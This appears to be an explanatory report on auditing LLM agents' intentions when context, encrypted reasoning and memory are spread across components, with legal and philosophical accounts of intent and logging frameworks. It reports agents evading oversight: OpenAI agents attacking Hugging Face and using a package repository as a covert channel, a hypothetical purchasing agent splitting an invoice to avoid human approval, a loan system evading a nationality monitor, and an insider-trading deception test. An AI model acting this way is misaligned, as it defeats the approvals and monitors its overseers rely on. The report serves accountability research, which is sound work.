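# Auditing the Intentions of Language Model Agents Whose Reasoning and Memory Are Spread Across Components

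## How an agent's reasoning and memory come to be spread out

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools, store notes and act over many steps. When an agent does something its operators did not want, they usually ask what it was trying to do. This is hard to answer because the agent's state is spread across several components. A component is any part that holds or changes this state, such as a call to the model, a file of notes, a tool or another agent. One component may hold the plan and another may hold a month-old note that shaped it, while the component that acts has access to neither.

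Auditing an agent means reconstructing what it did and judging it, usually afterwards and from records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an example. After OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to form an independent view of how the agents had behaved. Monitoring means watching an agent while it runs, when someone can still stop it. Interpretability research tries to explain which activity inside the model produces which output. People often confuse the three, partly because they share tools. But a monitor can block a payment without anyone learning why the agent tried to make it, and an interpretability researcher can find that a model represents a spending limit at some step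 without knowing whether the limit influenced what it bought. An auditor may use both kinds of work, but still has to explain what happened and why.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may access on the machine, any standing instructions from the user, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. Each message in the prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces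 a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Codex resends the whole conversation history with every call and does not rely on OpenAI's servers to store it. The agent therefore carries forward from one step to the next only what the software puts back into the prompt.

The closing message is also a poor guide to what the agent did. As Bolin points out, the main output of a coding agent is often the code it has changed on the machine, and the closing message is only a report on it. Permissions vary by component too. The restrictions in the Codex prompt cover the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. To determine whether an act was allowed, an auditor has to know which tool performed it.

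### What drops out of the context window

The text a model reads in one call and the text it produces must together fit in its context window. This window is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and according to *REMORY* (2026) the windows of current agents hold roughly 200,000 to one million tokens. When a long task exceeds this limit, the software usually replaces the conversation so far with something much shorter, a process called compaction.

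*Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, shows that an agent can lose details when compaction replaces its earlier context with a summary. The agent read eight synthetic review articles on ageing research, about 329,000 tokens in total, and had to write a comparison. Without context management, its context grew to 335,279 tokens. With compaction set to begin at 180,000 tokens, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything before it, and the agent wrote its final answer from a context of fewer than 6,000 tokens. A search of the summary for six facts from the articles found all three that were central to the task and none of the three from appendix tables.

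This was a single run, with facts chosen to illustrate the expected split, and the search looked only for short strings such as "18" and "60", which could appear in a summary for other reasons. It does not show how often summaries lose important information. But once compaction has removed a detail, later calls cannot use it unless the agent fetches it again. Losing rules and reasons is more worrying for an auditor than losing table cells, because an agent that breaks a rule after compaction may no longer have had the rule in its context. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists summarising an agent's history without losing critical constraints as an open problem.

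Software can also clear old tool results from the context window. It replaces each result with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call, because the agent can call the tool again. The window then shows that the agent opened a file but not what the file contained, and the file may have changed since. An operator can still keep a full log elsewhere, but it would record more than the model had available when it acted. An auditor needs to know both what the full log contains and what the model had available at the time.

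Some compacted histories are unreadable. Early versions of Codex had the model write a plain-text summary. Codex now calls a dedicated OpenAI service, which returns a list of items including an encrypted one that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". *REMORY* pairs the written summary with a learned neural memory that is not text.

### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

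Current models usually write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Most people who run agents on commercial models cannot read it, although it seems the obvious place to look for an intention. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on Anthropic's newer models. Each response also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer's software passes back so that the model can continue where it left off. OpenAI's programming interface works similarly. The reasoning takes up room in the context window, but developers never receive its text.

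The companies give several reasons for withholding the full reasoning from customers. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for the older models o3 and o4-mini, mentions safety. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* is mostly about distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. It adds that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption keeps out of a leaked transcript. An auditor with the provider's cooperation may be able to read the full reasoning, but one who works only from the customer's records has at most a paraphrase by another model.

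How long the reasoning lasts depends on the model and its settings. Most of Anthropic's recent models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns in the context window, where a turn is everything between one user message and the next. Its older models lose that reasoning when a new user message arrives. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 also dropped earlier reasoning by default. The GPT-5.6 models keep it, but only for models of the same family. If an operator switches to a different family halfway through a task, the new model sees the earlier messages and actions without the reasoning behind them, so it may continue a plan whose purpose it has to guess.

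Reasoning is easier to record when a model's weights are published, because whoever runs the model can log everything it writes. The agent itself still does not keep it all. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its open-weight models, tells developers to keep the reasoning while the model is still calling tools and to drop it from later prompts once the model has given its final message.

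### Notes, sub-agents and shared places

Agents write things down to get around the limits of the context window. A scratchpad holds working notes for the length of one task. The research agent in Isabella He's guide had a tool for recording findings that lasted one session, and Codex has a tool for updating a task plan. A memory store is a set of files or a database that later runs can read. Agents still need such stores even with larger context windows, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), because a window does not persist between sessions and gives no way to search months of history.

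With Anthropic's memory tool, the model decides when to create, edit, rename or delete a file. Unless the operator keeps old versions, the store contains only the current notes, which may differ from those the agent acted on. Notes also don't always originate with the agent. *AI Agent Systems* warns that text from an untrusted web page or tool can end up in memory and change behaviour in later sessions, and calls for research on memory provenance, the record of where a stored item came from.

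Some agents delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, which works in its own context window and reports back. The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), a digest of advice from Anthropic, puts the typical report at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, after work that may have used tens of thousands. The lead agent bases its decisions on that report. If the sub-agent took a shortcut and left it out of the report, the shortcut won't show up in the lead agent's own trace, the ordered record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results.

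Agents can also affect one another through places that nobody designed as memory, such as a wiki that several of them edit or a cache of software packages. OpenAI wrote in its account of the Hugging Face attack that it had given agents access to a package manager so they could install software, and that it meant most of its agents to stay isolated from one another. The agents used the package repository as a message board. An audit can therefore start from a diagram of the components that engineers built, but the diagram may omit some of the places through which agents affect one another.

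### The proposals of 2023

The idea of finding an agent's aims by reading what passes between its parts predates most of these systems. In 2023, AutoGPT, an open-source program that chained calls to a language model and stored the results, prompted much discussion of such designs. Colognese (2023), in *Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems*, saw the design as an opportunity to monitor a system's objectives. To achieve anything in the world, a system has to act, observe the result and adjust, so information about its objective has to persist from one call to the next. In an AutoGPT-like system, that information has to travel through channels between modules, which carry ordinary language by default. A human or another model could read every channel and shut the system down if a bad objective appeared.

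Colognese wrote that this could fail if the objective did not pass through the channels, or if it passed in a form the overseer could not recognise. Pressure to make the whole system efficient could push the modules towards a compressed private code, and a deceptive model could deliberately write innocent-looking text. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a reply from the same year, added that text may not mean to the model what it means to a human reader, even without pressure to hide anything. Its evidence included "glitch tokens", odd strings that caused unpredictable behaviour in some GPT-3 models.

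The proposal assumed, as Colognese stated, that a single model call could not successfully pursue an objective. This assumption is less plausible now, because a reasoning model may, according to OpenAI, produce tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before it responds. That is enough to form a plan, reject it and form another before another module receives any output. The assumption also leaves out the case in which training has given the model a standing tendency, which would be present in every call without being passed along in messages. Colognese recognised this possibility for deception and hoped that tests of the model would catch it before deployment.

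The argument that a long task requires some record of its objective still seems sound, but that record may now sit in an encrypted block of reasoning or an encrypted compaction item, which the operator stores and sends back at every call without being able to read. People discussing this in 2023 worried about models hiding information from their overseers. For an outside auditor today, the more immediate obstacle is encryption that the model's provider applies for its own reasons.

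### A purchasing agent

In an invented example, a company runs a purchasing agent with a planner, an executor, a memory store and a payment tool. The planner and the executor are both language models, each with its own context window. Payments above $5,000 need a human's approval. A supplier sends an invoice for $8,400, and the agent pays it as two payments of $4,200. Neither exceeds the limit, so the agent makes both without human approval.

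An auditor goes through the agent's components. The memory store contains a three-week-old note that reads "large invoices stall; pay in parts". The planner wrote only "follow the usual procedure". The executor received one payment at a time, and each, taken alone, was an ordinary payment below the approval limit. No component contains a statement that the agent wanted to avoid approval.

Three explanations fit. The agent may have split the invoice to avoid approval. It may have followed a habit inherited from the note, without the approval rule affecting this run. Or it may have misread the supplier's terms, which mention instalments, and believed the money was due in two parts.

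The amounts do not show which explanation is right. Two is the smallest number of payments that would keep each one under the limit, but a simple instalment plan could also split $8,400 into two equal halves. The planner's phrase "the usual procedure" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the note, to the supplier's terms, or to a way round the limit that the planner had reasoned about at length in text the company never received. The explanations could also be true together. An earlier run might have written the note three weeks before because approval was slow and splitting invoices avoided it, and the present run might have followed the note without that aim.

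## Deciding what would count as an intention, and whose it is

The three explanations of the split invoice differ on what the purchasing agent intended. To choose between them, an auditor needs a meaning of "intended" that fits software. Researchers often start with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may credit a system with beliefs and goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this taking the intentional stance. Some other philosophers also require a structure inside the system that expresses the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, follow Dennett, partly because his view is more permissive. On this view, an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary.

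The purchasing agent's aim is not written in any of its components, so an auditor who took the stricter view would have to keep looking for it, perhaps inside the model. On Dennett's view, the auditor can immediately ask which aim best predicts the payments.

Predicting an agent's behavior isn't enough to establish the intention behind one payment, though. Someone may correctly predict that the agent's payments will escape approval even if approval has nothing to do with why the agent makes them. A goal is an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about across changes in circumstances, while an intention is an outcome that was a reason for a particular act rather than a side effect of it.

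### The reason for a particular act

According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended an outcome of its act if some other act would have been just as good for the agent had the same outcome been guaranteed under that act. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and, as he knew he would, destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay regardless, but he would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intended the payment and not the loss of the car.

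Their formal version uses a causal model, a diagram of variables and the links between them, which represents the world as the agent believes it to be. A policy is a rule for choosing an act from what the agent observes. A setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out, and U is the total value to the agent of what happens. An agent that follows policy π in setting e intentionally causes an outcome O if there are an alternative policy π′, a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and a set of settings W for each outcome in Y (with e among those for O), such that

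E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed in the settings W to what π would have produced]

and no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies the inequality. The left side is the value the agent expected from what it did. The right side is the value it would have expected from the alternative if the alternative had delivered the outcomes in Y for free. Bob could add Alice's car to the list of guaranteed outcomes without upsetting the inequality, which is why Y has to be as small as possible.

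W has to be small for a similar reason. Suppose the company's approval system sometimes goes offline without warning and lets every payment through. On those days the agent does not intentionally avoid approval by splitting an invoice, because a single payment would have avoided it too.

We can apply this to the $8,400 invoice with invented numbers. Suppose a prompt payment on the right terms is worth 10 to the purchasing agent. Making a second payment lowers that value by 1 because of the extra steps, while waiting for approval and breaking the supplier's terms each lower it by 4.

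| What the agent believes | Value of splitting | Value of a single payment | Value of a single payment if no human will review it | Did it intend to avoid approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval will delay a single payment | 9 | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| The supplier's terms require two parts | 9 | 6 | 6 | No |
| Both | 9 | 2 | 6 | Yes, along with meeting the terms |

An agent with either of the first two beliefs values splitting at 9 and a single payment at 6, so it behaves the same way in both cases, and only the guarantee distinguishes them. An agent with both beliefs has two reasons to split. Guaranteeing one outcome raises the value of a single payment to 6, which is still less than 9, while guaranteeing both raises it to 10. The smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality therefore contains both, so the agent intended both.

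Under this definition, an agent intends the means to its end as well as the end, so the purchasing agent that expected a delay intended to avoid approval even if it cared only about paying promptly. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot sent for coffee also intends to get the beans and, if necessary, to prevent anyone from switching it off first. The purchasing agent's aim of paying on time would explain why it avoided approval, but would not show that it did so by accident.

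The inherited note is a harder case. Ward and colleagues discuss an old philosophical example in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, nervously loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he did not believe the pedestrian was his uncle. A planner that read "large invoices stall; pay in parts" might likewise have intended to prevent a stall without knowing that the stall was a human checking the payment. The executor received one payment at a time, and if it did not know about the larger invoice, it could not have intended to keep that invoice from going through approval.

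The definition covers outcomes that the agent wanted, which lawyers call direct intent. It leaves out side effects that the agent foresaw and accepted, which an auditor may also care about. If a purchasing agent split an invoice for other reasons but knew that this bypassed the approver, its operators would still want to know. The formal version also allows only one decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The purchasing agent's planner and executor each make decisions, and Ward and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

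They also say it is unclear how well language models fit their assumption that an agent uses a causal model and responds optimally to changes. Since nobody can inspect an agent's beliefs directly, they offer a second version based on behaviour alone, which an auditor can test by rerunning the episode with the outcome guaranteed.

### How well a goal predicts the choices

Goals show up over many acts, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number for them. They start with a candidate goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a value. For every level of success that an agent could reach, they take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. This avoids assuming that only a perfect agent has goals. From these policies they pick the one that best predicts the system's actual choices,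 and the score is the margin by which it beats a blind guess:

score = max over m of the average of [ ln m(choice | situation) − ln(1/n) ]

Here m ranges over the policies just described and n is the number of options. If an episode contains several choices, their terms are added. The unit is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms.

Suppose the purchasing agent splits 90% of large invoices and pays the rest in one go. The candidate goal is to avoid approval, worth +1 if the payment avoids it and −1 if not. Splitting always avoids approval, and paying in one go never does. The policies to compare split with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where a larger β means a stronger preference for the better option. The policy that best predicts the agent's choices splits 90% of the time, so e^(2β) = 9 and β = ln 3, about 1.10. Its average log probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln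 0.1, or −0.325. Giving each option a probability of ½ yields ln ½, or −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats, which is also ln 2 minus the entropy of the agent's choices. An agent that split 80% of invoices would score 0.19, and one that split every invoice would score 0.69, the maximum with two options.

A different goal, paying in instalments, is worth +1 if the supplier gets its money in two parts and −1 otherwise. Under this goal the two options rank in the same order, so it also scores 0.37. The goal of getting as many approvals as possible scores 0.37 too, because a system that reliably fails at something is as predictable as one that succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest giving a negative score to any system that does worse than random. That would rule out the approval goal but leave the other two tied.

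Separating the two goals requires a different mix of invoices. Suppose half the invoices are too small to need approval, and the agent splits only 10% of these. The goal of paying in instalments now scores 0, because the agent splits half of all invoices overall and the goal doesn't predict which ones. The goal of avoiding approval still predicts what happens to the large invoices but makes no prediction about the small ones, so it scores half of 0.37, about 0.18. This lower score is better evidence than the 0.37 was, because the rival goal no longer predicts the agent's behaviour.

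However, there may be no mix of invoices that can distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a choice affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high on the intermediate outcome as on the final one, when each is scored using the goal that best fits the choice. If splitting invoices speeds up payment only by avoiding approval, the agent will look at least as intent on avoiding approval as on speeding up payment.

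The score also depends on which outcomes the auditor thinks to measure. A goal defined on the agent's own actions can fit any deterministic policy perfectly, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would show very little. If the auditor overlooks the outcome that matters, the score may be misleadingly low.

Goals that are easy to achieve also score low, even for an agent that always achieves them. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated grid, the best policy's score for reaching the target fell, because more policies would have reached it. If most of a company's invoices were under $5,000, most of its payments would avoid approval whatever its agent's goal. Finally, logs can provide the agent's choices, but calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, so an auditor would need a test copy of the payment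 system.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

The table of values above assumed the agent's beliefs were known, but an auditor doesn't know them. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer who knows two can make a reasonable guess at the third. With animals, researchers can often assume the desires, such as food or escape, and infer the beliefs from what the animal does. With language models, they are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, so they have to guess at both from the actions.

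Many pairs of belief and goal besides those in the three explanations would lead an agent to split the invoice. The agent might, for example, have wrongly believed that the payment tool could send at most $5,000 at a time, and wanted only for the money to arrive. An auditor who knew what the agent believed would have a good idea of its goal, but the two payments alone are not enough to establish either.

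A model's beliefs also depend on its prompt far more than a person's depend on what they have just read. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt that said it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt changed what the model believed about itself. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the roles it was given in prompts from MASK, an honesty test, once it was told it could stop role-playing. One such role is a Secret Service agent who hides a security breach from the President. A false statement in a trace may therefore be a lie, role-play or a mistake caused by the prompt.

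The closest case to a distributed agent that Smith and colleagues discuss comes from work by Farquhar and colleagues. One instance of a model summarised loan applications, and another read each summary and made the decision. Training rewarded the system for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The system learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities more critically, which avoided the penalty and still influenced the decision. This could have been a plan to conceal information, or a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities with no awareness of why. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow. The same uncertainty applies to a purchasing agent that splits invoices because a note told it to.

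Some of this uncertainty may exist because there is no fact to discover. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who has forgotten a keycard and believes it is "at home", but has no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. If approval and delay have always come together in the purchasing agent's experience, there may likewise be no fact about which of them it was avoiding.

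An auditor has more evidence when an agent uses tools, because the agent's actions can contradict what it says. In a plain conversation, a model's statements are its only actions, so when two of them conflict it is hard to tell which one reflects its belief. If the purchasing agent reported that it had followed the supplier's terms, but its log showed that it had never opened them and nobody had put them in its prompt, the instalment explanation would look weak. If it had looked up the approval limit just before choosing the two amounts, the evasion explanation would look much stronger.

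But tool calls do not establish what an agent intended. In one widely used test, a model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If the model trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. A denial would contradict the trade, yet Smith and colleagues still ask whether the model believed the scenario or thought it had been told to play a dishonest trader. They also warn that behaviour outside constructed tests can be harder to label, since it has more possible causes. Tool calls seem to reveal more about beliefs than about goals. A lookup shows that the agent had a piece of information, but the auditor still has to work out what the agent wanted it for.

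### Whose intention it was

If the evidence points to an aim of avoiding approval, that aim may have come from the old note. Whether it is the agent's own depends on whether the memory store counts as part of the agent.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he retrieved the address, because the notebook plays the same part in his life that memory plays in hers. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and his belief differs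 from Otto's only because their notebooks differ.

Two copies of the purchasing agent with the same model and instructions but different notes would be like Otto and his twin. An auditor who examined only the model would find no difference between them. Clark and Chalmers require the notebook to be reliably available when Otto needs it. A file that the software loads at the start of every run would seem to meet this requirement, but a note that turns up only when a search happens to match it meets it less well.

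The comparison is limited because Otto writes his own notebook, while a memory store can contain text from a web page or another agent. Otto's notebook also holds a belief about an address, whereas "pay in parts" is an instruction whose reason nobody recorded. It seems fair to treat the note as part of the information the purchasing agent had, but not as proof of the agent's present purpose.

A purpose might instead belong to the components together. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that a group such as a company can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from those of most of its members. In a software version of the kind of case they discuss, three checkers assess whether an invoice is genuine and whether the goods arrived, and the company pays only if both are true. One checker answers yes to both questions, one answers yes only to the first,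 and one answers yes only to the second. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so a system that counts the votes question by question will pay, although two of the three checkers would have refused. An auditor who asked each checker what it would do and took the majority answer would wrongly conclude that the system would refuse to pay.

System-level intent is a purpose that explains what the components do together, whether or not it is stated in any one of them. A surprising result alone is not enough to establish such a purpose.

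American courts have faced a similar problem with companies. In 1987 an appeals court upheld a conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals, in a case that resembles the split invoice. *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987) describes how a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on thirty-one occasions. Each time he gave one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Treasury rules required the bank to report cash transactions above that amount. At trial, McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted, and the bank was convicted.

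The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, adds that flagrant indifference to its legal duties as an organisation was a second way to show that the bank broke the rule wilfully.

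Later courts have been more reluctant to pool intent, and have often looked for a single employee who had it. If one employee knows the rule and another knows the transaction, together they have the information needed to see the violation, but combining two employees' innocent aims does not produce a guilty one. By the same reasoning, if the planner had the rule and the executor made the payments, an auditor could say that the purchasing agent as a whole had the information that an $8,400 payment needed approval. That would not show that the agent set out to evade the rule. Indifference may fit better, and would apply to the company if it had built the agent so that no component ever saw the invoice and the rule together.

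### The objection that these are not normal agents

All of this assumes that there is something stable enough to have an intention. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models are not agents in the normal sense. To treat something as an agent, they say, an observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, recognise it as the same agent within a session and in later ones, and describe it without contradiction. Language models make each of these difficult because they keep no record from one call to the next, choose their output partly at random, react strongly to small changes in wording and deal with the world only through text.

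Perrier and Bennett do not think that memory or tools solve this problem, because memory only adds text to the prompt, and the model's next output can still contradict it. If two agents share a model and part of a memory store, it is unclear whether they are two agents or one. A company also has no body, but stable institutions such as the law maintain its identity.

The obvious reply is that an auditor does not need a normal agent. On Dennett's view, a claim about intention is good if it predicts behaviour. A claim about one invoice has to predict only what the agent would have done if a few things about that invoice had been different, so the agent does not have to be the same one next month. The agent's behaviour can also be partly random, since the goal-directedness score still applies to an agent that splits nine invoices in ten.

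Perrier and Bennett consider a related reply, that only functionality matters, and accept that identity may matter little in some uses. They expect it to matter more for complex planning with high stakes. They are probably right when an auditor wants to generalise. If changing "settle this invoice" to "pay this invoice" stops the agent splitting it, a claim that the agent avoids approval will predict very little, however well it fits the original episode. Auditors can check for this instability, and they have to measure it separately for each agent. Perrier and Bennett call for such measurements before, during and after deployment.

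### Five grades of claim

"The agent meant to avoid approval" could mean several things, each needing a different amount of evidence. The ordering below is this report's own and runs roughly from the easiest claim to support to the hardest, but a later claim could be true of a system even if some earlier ones are not.

1. The act occurred. The records show two payments of $4,200 against one invoice for $8,400, and no approval. The auditor also has to show that the rule covers them. McDonough's use of several cheques made no difference, because the Treasury defined a transaction by the cash that changed hands. A company rule about "payments above $5,000" leaves more room for argument than one about invoices.

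2. The acting component had the information that it was breaking a rule. The executor did not have it if it saw only one payment at a time. The planner had it if the approval rule was in its context window when it chose the amounts. Adding up what all the components knew does not support this claim.

3. The outcome was a reason for the act. This is intention as Ward and colleagues define it. If the agent had known that no human would review a single payment of $8,400, it would have had no reason to prefer two.

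4. The aim recurs in other situations. The agent splits invoices above the limit and leaves smaller ones whole, and when the company lowers the limit to $3,000 it starts splitting invoices for $4,000. One episode cannot show this.

5. The components jointly pursued the outcome. When something blocks one route, other components adjust and the outcome still comes about. If the payment tool began to reject two payments to the same supplier on one day, for example, the planner might schedule the second for the next morning and save a note telling later runs to do the same. A planner that copies an old note and an executor that carries out whatever it receives would not meet this standard, even if every large invoice escaped approval.

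## Securing a record that can be trusted

An auditor can support these claims only with records that someone began keeping before the act. If the company did not store what was in the planner's context window when the planner chose the two amounts, nobody can reliably reconstruct it.

### What to record for each component

A company that may one day have to explain its agent's intentions should keep:

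- the exact context of every model call, in order, with the model version and settings;
- the reasoning as the model wrote it, or the encrypted copy if the provider returns nothing else, since the provider may be able to open it later;
- every read and write of a memory store, with the version of the item, its source and the time of writing;
- the full arguments and results of every tool call, including calls that failed or that a policy check blocked;
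- the real effects, such as a changed file or a bank transfer, observed by something other than the agent;
- the identity of the model, agent, user account or human approver behind each step;
- the parent run, so that an auditor can connect a sub-agent's work to the task it came from;
- the clock time of each action.

Clock times are easy to overlook. METR's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack had approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct.

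Even a complete log does not show which entry influenced which. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links between entries by how they were established. The software that runs the agent can record directly that the planner read a note. It usually can't record that the note changed the planner's decision, because that depends on what the planner would have done without the note. Someone has to infer this, for instance by rerunning the episode without the note. The weakest evidence comes from links that the agent declares itself, such as a citation or a stated reason.

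### How records go missing

Some gaps in the record are deliberate, because compaction removes text and providers withhold reasoning, but others are accidental. Most of METR's transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because of resets to the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked. An unknown fraction of the transcripts also ended early. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could make this estimate only because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

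Logs can also stop without anyone noticing. OpenAI (2026) described in an incident report on its status page how it lost audit logs for its developer platform. In November 2025 it split one service into several, and one of the new services lacked a setting it needed to publish its logs. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It discovered the problem in February 2026, after a customer report, and fixed it in under two and a half hours.

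Recovering the lost entries was harder. OpenAI could rebuild some from its databases, but not the details of who had made each change, and for several kinds of update it could recover only the latest one. These logs covered things like access keys and user accounts, not the behaviour of agents. After a similar loss in the purchasing agent's memory store, an auditor would have the latest version of a note but no record of which run wrote it.

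### What makes an agent auditable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether a system complied with policy and, if it did not, who was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of using that evidence. The paper's main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

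They derive five conditions from what an auditor's verdict has to contain, and propose two measures for each.

| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, approvals and handovers | Share of phases in the record; total length of the missing phases |
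| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay from violation to determination |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Strength of protection on a four-level scale; time needed to verify the record |

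Suppose the purchasing agent's run contained five relevant actions: reading the note, opening the supplier's terms, delegating to the executor and making two payments. If the log omits the delegation, it covers 4/5 of the actions, or 0.8. If the entries for the note and the terms are complete, but each payment entry lacks the invoice number and the approver, two of its four required fields, then the average share of required fields present in the four entries is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 0.75.

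Despite those respectable scores, the auditor cannot tell from this log whether the agent broke a rule about invoices over $5,000, because nothing links the two payments to one invoice. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a field that a policy depends on is missing from every relevant entry, an auditor cannot determine from the record whether the agent followed the policy, and adding more entries with the same fields does not help.

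The paper illustrates lifecycle coverage with an agent that sends an email after consulting customer records. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent rewrote it and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one rewritten to get around the check. The paper also leaves open how to distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

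Nian and colleagues describe three classes of mechanism, because no single point in a system's life provides all the evidence. Detection happens before deployment, when a scan of the code might reveal that a payment tool writes no log. Enforcement happens during the run, when software intercepts an action, checks it against policy, asks for approval if necessary and records the outcome. Recovery happens afterwards, using whatever evidence survives. It cannot restore a field that left no trace, and signing an old log cannot show that nobody altered it beforehand.

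The measurements for all three come from tools that the paper's own authors developed. Their scanner reported 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects and classed 269 as critical. These are security flaws, such as tools that accept unchecked input from a model, so they are only indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit. The raw count deserves little weight. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

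Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls and produces a signed log, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so delay is a poor reason not to log tool calls.

The researchers embedded a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key could tell which agent wrote which part of a text without any log. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution accuracy was only about 22% to 24%. Other methods reached at most about 4%, but even 24% is far too low to assign responsibility. The paper does not report a complete audit of any deployed system.

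Nian and colleagues also propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure to accompany an agent. The card covers which actions and phases the system records, which policies it can check, how far it can trace responsibility, what protects the record, and what happens when logs are missing. They disclose on their sample card for Aegis that the system traces delegation only partly and has no recovery method of its own.

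All of this concerns what an agent did and whether it was allowed to do it. Even if the purchasing agent met all five conditions, the auditor might still not know whether it split the invoice to avoid approval.

### Making the agent declare a reason

Requiring an agent to state its intentions is one way to record more about them. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a coding agent that cannot run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) without declaring the kind of act and the reason for it.

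When the model proposes a command, the harness (the software that runs the agent's loop) first checks the declaration, which must include one of seven types and a reason at least 20 characters long. Collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work are read-only. Setting up the environment, making a lasting change, reverting an earlier change and cleaning up alter something. If the declaration is incomplete, the harness rejects the command and the model has to try again. Otherwise it runs the command, compares the files before and after, checks the changes against the declared type, and records the declaration, the effects and any mismatch in a journal.

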